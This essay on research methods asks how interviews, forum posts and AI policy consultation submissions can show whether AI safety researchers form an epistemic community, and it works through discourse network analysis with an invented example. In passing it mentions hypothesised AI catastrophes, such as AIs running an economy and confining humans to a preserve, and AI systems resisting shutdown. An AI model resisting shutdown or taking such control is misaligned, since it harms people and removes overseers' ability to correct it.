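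Other respondents described catastrophes that could count as existential but that a list of standard scenarios could easily leave out. Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy trust in institutions such as banks, and that the economy might never recover. Daniel Filan imagined AIs running an economy that hardly needed people and keeping humans in something like a wildlife preserve the size of Australia.

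Interviews also reveal when people dislike a question. Participants often told McLean that his definition of human-level AI was poor, then answered a question they preferred. Many had little confidence in the probability they gave for catastrophe and thought asking for one was unhelpful. A questionnaire would usually record these people's answers as a number or a blank.

The interviewer also affects the answers. McLean often had to push people to describe a concrete catastrophe, and four leaned strongly towards the view that events would be too complicated for a simple story. Some scenarios may sound more definite in his report than they were in the respondents' minds. He also changed the questions gradually in response to feedback, so early and late interviews are not fully comparable. The answers are now old, and forecasts about language models from 2023 are weak evidence of what the same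 people expect in 2026.

### Reasons given in public

Interviews and forums have an advantage over surveys because they record why people believe something. Those reasons matter for Haas's causal criterion, since matching probabilities alone can't show that a group meets it. Public argument also has an advantage over interviews because other people reply, and the author has to defend the claim, qualify it or give it up. When a critic rejects a laboratory experiment as too artificial, for example, the exchange shows what each side accepts as evidence. The comments on Clarke and colleagues' survey revealed an ambiguity in the definition of an AI catastrophe that the 75 sets of answers could not have shown. Anyone can also reread a public thread and check the coding, whereas interview transcripts are often confidential.

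Forums are the better source for finding out what the arguments are, but a poor one for counting who accepts them. The reasons people give in public may still differ from the ones that persuaded them. Someone who came to worry about AI because a trusted friend did will probably write about technical arguments, since the friend's opinion would convince few strangers.

Forum posts may also leave out the field's most widely shared beliefs. Few people write a post to defend something that all their readers accept, so an investigator who counts only explicit claims will find many disputes but miss what everyone takes for granted. McLean chose interviews partly because many ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations. Coders can recover some of these beliefs from posts by recording what a writer assumes as well as what they state. If a post compares three ways to stop AI systems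 from resisting shutdown, its author probably thinks that resistance is possible. Such inferences are easy to get wrong, but the investigator can check a random sample by asking the authors whether they agree.

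## Comparing policy submissions

Forum posters choose their own subjects, so someone who never mentions export controls may have had nothing to say about them. In a government consultation, everyone gets the same questions at the same time, and organisations answer on the record. For example, the US telecommunications agency NTIA asked 34 questions in April 2023 about how to hold people accountable for AI systems. Answers to consultations are most relevant to the last of Haas's criteria, a common policy enterprise. They also show what each organisation wrote before anyone negotiated a joint text like the Singapore Consensus.

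### From statements to coalitions

Discourse network analysis turns such documents into a graph of who agrees with whom. Leifeld (2017), in *Discourse Network Analysis*, describes a procedure that comes down to six steps:

1. Code each statement as a speaker, a claim, a position for or against, and a date. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), for instance, urged NTIA not to restrict models whose weights are publicly available. (Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves.) A coder would record the centre as opposing the claim "government should restrict open-weight models".
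2. Make a table with a row for each speaker and a column for each claim. Repeating a claim doesn't count extra.
3. Link speakers who take the same side. The strength of a link is the number of claims on which they do so. Make a second network for claims on which they take opposite sides.
4. Subtract the second network from the first.
5. Correct for long submissions by dividing each link by the average number of claims that the two speakers address.
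6. Use a community-detection program to find clusters of speakers with strong links.

Leifeld presents the subtraction and the division as alternative corrections, but an investigator can use both. In this invented example, four organisations respond to a consultation:

| Invented organisation | Require safety tests before release | Restrict open weights | Fund a public testing institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
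| Safety non-profit | For | For | For |
| AI company | For | Silent | For |
| Open-source foundation | Against | Against | For |
| Business association | Against | Silent | For |

The links between them are:

| Pair | Same side | Opposite sides | Difference | Average claims addressed | Corrected link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-profit and company | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| Foundation and association | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
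| Non-profit and foundation | 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −0.33 |
| Non-profit and association | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Company and foundation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Company and association | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Everyone wants the testing institute, so a network based on agreement alone would link all four organisations. Subtracting the conflicts leaves two coalitions.

The correction for length matters because comments on the 2025 US AI Action Plan ranged from a few words to over 40,000 (Meyers, 2025, *From Individual Voices to Collective Insight*). If two organisations each address 20 claims and agree on five, with no conflicts, their uncorrected link is 5. If two others address only the same two claims and agree on both, their uncorrected link is 2. After the correction, the first link is 0.25 and the second is 1.

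Leifeld illustrates the method with German pension policy, using 7,249 statements that 246 organisations made in a newspaper over nine years. One dominant coalition gave way to two opposing ones, and the newer one, which favoured privatisation, then became established. A similar analysis of AI safety over time could show whether a common policy aim was forming or breaking up. But Leifeld warns that two camps will appear by design if all the claims are arguments for or against a single proposal, so finding two camps in a debate about one bill would not be very informative.

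Researchers can compare the policies proposed in submissions or the reasons given for them, but testing Haas's definition requires both. Two organisations might support limits on chip exports, one to keep dangerous systems under control and the other to stay ahead of China. A researcher who coded only the policy would count them as allies, although they might share no causal beliefs.

### The available consultations

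Most of the material comes from four consultations. The table's figures come from NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* and *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, the AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and NITRD, the US government research programme that published the Action Plan comments.

| Consultation | Began | Responses |
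| --- | --- | --- |
| NTIA, AI accountability | April 2023 | Over 1,440 |
| NTIA, open model weights | February 2024 | 332 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2024 | 427 in the opening consultation, then 354 on the first draft |
| US AI Action Plan | February 2025 | 10,068 |

Most of these responses can't be used to compare organisations, because individuals submitted about 1,250 of the comments on accountability and institutions only about 175. Industry accounted for 48% of the institutional comments (roughly 84), advocacy groups for 37% (roughly 65) and research organisations for 15% (roughly 26). The totals can also be uncertain. Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives 362 comments on open weights, 30 more than NTIA does.

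An advantage of the EU process is that participants could comment on successive drafts, so an investigator might see which objections they kept making. By the end, over 1,400 stakeholders had submitted more than 1,600 pieces of feedback, according to CEPIC, a picture-industry association. Access to the texts may be a problem. The opening questionnaire said only that contributions "may be made publicly available", according to the copy that COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, published with its answers. If investigators had to rely on texts that organisations chose to publish themselves, they would have another self-selected sample.

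Some consultations don't let researchers see who made each claim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) received over 60 submissions on its draft but summarises them without attribution, in line with the privacy terms on its feedback form. A discourse network could therefore include only the submissions that respondents published themselves.

Official summaries are a poor substitute for coding the documents. NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024) describes views supported by a "significant plurality (if not majority)" of commenters, and adds that most of these views fit the agency's own recommendations. Such a summary can also hide different motives. More than 90% of the organisations that commented on accountability mentioned the importance of privacy and data protection. NTIA's examples include Access Now, a digital rights group, and Business Roundtable,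 an association of chief executives that wanted a federal privacy law partly so that companies would face consistent rules across the country.

### What published analyses have found

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) is the analysis that comes closest to identifying a safety community. They used a language model to sort the Action Plan comments by type of institution and by "worldview", assigning each comment up to two of six worldviews. After discarding 485 comments as off-topic, unserious or too vague, they had 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "civil society". They also read 45 submissions closely.

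Carvão and colleagues found that technology companies mostly wanted American leadership in AI and light regulation, but disagreed about openness and safety. Meta, for instance, opposed export controls on open model weights, while Anthropic wanted to restrict exports of certain weights. Companies and investors with quite different worldviews wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Civil society groups emphasized accountability more and were more open to local experiments.

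One of the six worldviews is "Safety Advocate", which the instructions to the model define as giving priority to long-term and catastrophic risks. It would be a mistake to treat this group as AI safety researchers, for several reasons:

- The discussion of safety advocates draws on only two submissions, from Anthropic and Intel. Intel's proposals there concern secure hardware, privacy and tracing components through the supply chain, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.
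- The 45 submissions included one from the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for laws against catastrophic AI risks, but the discussion doesn't mention it.
- The instructions told the model to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it emphasised American leadership in international competition. A safety organisation that presented its case in those terms would use up one of its two labels.
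- "Civil society" includes PepsiCo, JPMorgan Chase and thousands of private individuals, so its overall pattern reveals almost nothing about safety non-profits.

A worldview is also too broad to show a common policy aim, because two safety advocates could disagree about every proposal in the consultation and still get the same label.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) applied topic modelling to the Action Plan submissions. Individuals wrote about how AI would affect their lives, while other groups were more concerned with its development. The final plan mostly reflected private-sector concerns. Leifeld warns that coding by topic alone can put opponents in the same coalition. For example, it might group Meta with Anthropic on exporting model weights.

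The Institute for Progress (IFP) used AI to extract policy recommendations from all 10,068 submissions and put them in a searchable database. The database is closer to what discourse network analysis requires, but an investigator would still have to match recommendations that express the same claim in different words, and go back to the submissions to find proposals that organisations opposed. A helpful precaution is to attach verbatim quotes to each topic, as the system for coding EU consultations in *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) does, so that readers can check the coding against the source.

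#### Evidence as a clue to shared standards

Submissions may also reveal what people accept as evidence, which is relevant to Haas's criterion of shared tests of validity. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and roughly eight times as many research articles.

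About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, and the share didn't differ reliably between types of commenter once the analysis allowed for differences between individual organisations. Companies, universities and advocacy groups all cite preprints, so the practice is a poor marker of an AI safety community.

Tran and colleagues interpret their results by distinguishing "issue advocates", who narrow the choice of policies, from "honest brokers", who widen it. They call the low number of citations from businesses "clear evidence" of issue advocacy. That seems too strong, because they didn't record which policies a comment supported or why it cited a source, and an organisation can cite 50 papers in favour of one proposal. Their distinction also differs from Haas's distinction between epistemic communities and interest groups. Members of an epistemic community have a policy aim,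 so they could well be issue advocates who know the research.

### The submissions that are missing

None of these analyses isolates AI safety researchers. An investigator could do so by searching all four archives for every organisation in McAleese's inventory of the field and recording which ones didn't respond. Besides the Center for AI Policy, relevant respondents to the Action Plan included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and CSET, according to Just Security. Submissions from civil rights groups, business associations and open-source organisations would provide a comparison.

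Submissions from researchers writing in a personal capacity would be especially valuable. Carvão and colleagues found a comment from a Microsoft engineer that the language model had wrongly treated as the company's position. An investigator could look for more by matching individual commenters' names against author lists from safety papers, then checking each match by hand.

This search would have to include short comments. Tran and colleagues excluded comments under two pages because they were unlikely to be substantive, which removed 10,452 of the 13,698 they had collected. That was reasonable for a study of citations, but a safety researcher can support mandatory testing in one paragraph.

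### Organisations as the unit of analysis

A submission usually states an organisation's position, which its staff may disagree with or never have read. The open-weights comment from MLCommons, an AI benchmarking organisation, represented members of its safety working group that publish their models' weights as well as members that don't. MLCommons said there was room for both approaches. A discourse network would show MLCommons as a single point with one opinion.

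Organisations also differ greatly in size. Anthropic's entire safety staff would be one point in the network, the same as a non-profit with three employees. Giving Anthropic more weight would assume that all its researchers agreed with the company. A better solution would be to ask researchers, in a confidential survey, whether they supported the main claims in their employer's submission.

Joint letters create many links at once. If 20 organisations sign a letter that makes five claims, it links 190 pairs of organisations, each with a strength of 5 before any correction. The Open Source Initiative signed a joint letter on open weights and also sent its own, so a study that counted documents instead of organisations would include it twice. An investigator should calculate the network both with and without joint letters.

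Campaign templates are a more extreme case. Tran and colleagues show two nearly identical comments on AI and copyright, one from an animation artist and the other from a small business owner. Both people may sincerely believe what they sent, but they didn't arrive at the wording independently. Tran and colleagues removed such near-duplicates. A study of shared beliefs would do better to count the text once and record how many people sent it.

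Organisations without policy staff may not respond, and a university research group may never hear about a consultation. *Lost in Translation* (2025) found that the mix of respondents to AI consultations varied considerably between three countries, partly because the governments publicised the consultations differently. A network of submissions may therefore overrepresent safety organisations whose main work is advocacy.

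### Writing for a particular government

Organisations write submissions to persuade the people who will read them. The Action Plan consultation followed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and according to NITRD's description, the plan should keep burdensome requirements from hampering private innovation. An organisation that wanted a pause in AI development had an obvious reason to ask for something else. If no safety organisation asked for a pause, that would be weak evidence against the support for a pause or slowdown that AE Studio found among alignment researchers.

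The invented example shows how much silence on a topic can affect the link between two organizations. The AI company didn't mention open weights, and its link to the safety non-profit was 0.80. If it had stated its view, the link would be 1 if it supported restrictions and 0.33 if it opposed them.

Claims that please the government can also make organisations look more closely allied than they are. Suppose all four organisations added that America should lead the world in AI and needs more data centres. The link between the safety non-profit and the open-source foundation would rise from −0.33 to 0.20, though they would still disagree about testing and open weights. Investigators can reduce this effect by leaving out claims that nearly everyone supports, or by reporting them separately.

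Organisations also respond to one another. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Policy Debates* (2019) followed a policy debate for nine years and found evidence that agreement between allies reinforces itself, while conflict pushes opponents further apart. A consultation with a single deadline gives organisations less time to respond to each other publicly, but allies may exchange drafts beforehand.

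#### Why public positions still matter

An advocate of this method could reply that an epistemic community influences governments through the public advice its members send, not through their private doubts. Leifeld likewise counts only public statements as political discourse, because only those help actors achieve their goals. If 30 safety organisations independently recommend the same tests for the same reasons, that is good evidence of a common policy enterprise, even if some of their staff would have preferred a pause.

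Consistent advice over several years is persuasive evidence for the policy criterion but weaker evidence of shared causal beliefs, since an interest group can also be consistent for years. Haas's test of whether members withdraw when their causal beliefs fail would help distinguish an epistemic community from an interest group, and repeated consultations offer a rare chance to apply a similar test. An investigator could list the causal claims in safety organisations' submissions from 2023, identify those that later evidence had weakened, and check whether the organisations still made them in 2025.

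A change of government could also make an organisation drop a claim, but the EU was still drafting its code during the Action Plan consultation, so submissions to the two can be compared. An organisation that dropped a claim in Washington but kept making it in Brussels was probably adapting to its audience. If it dropped the claim in both places after contrary evidence appeared, a change of belief would be more likely.
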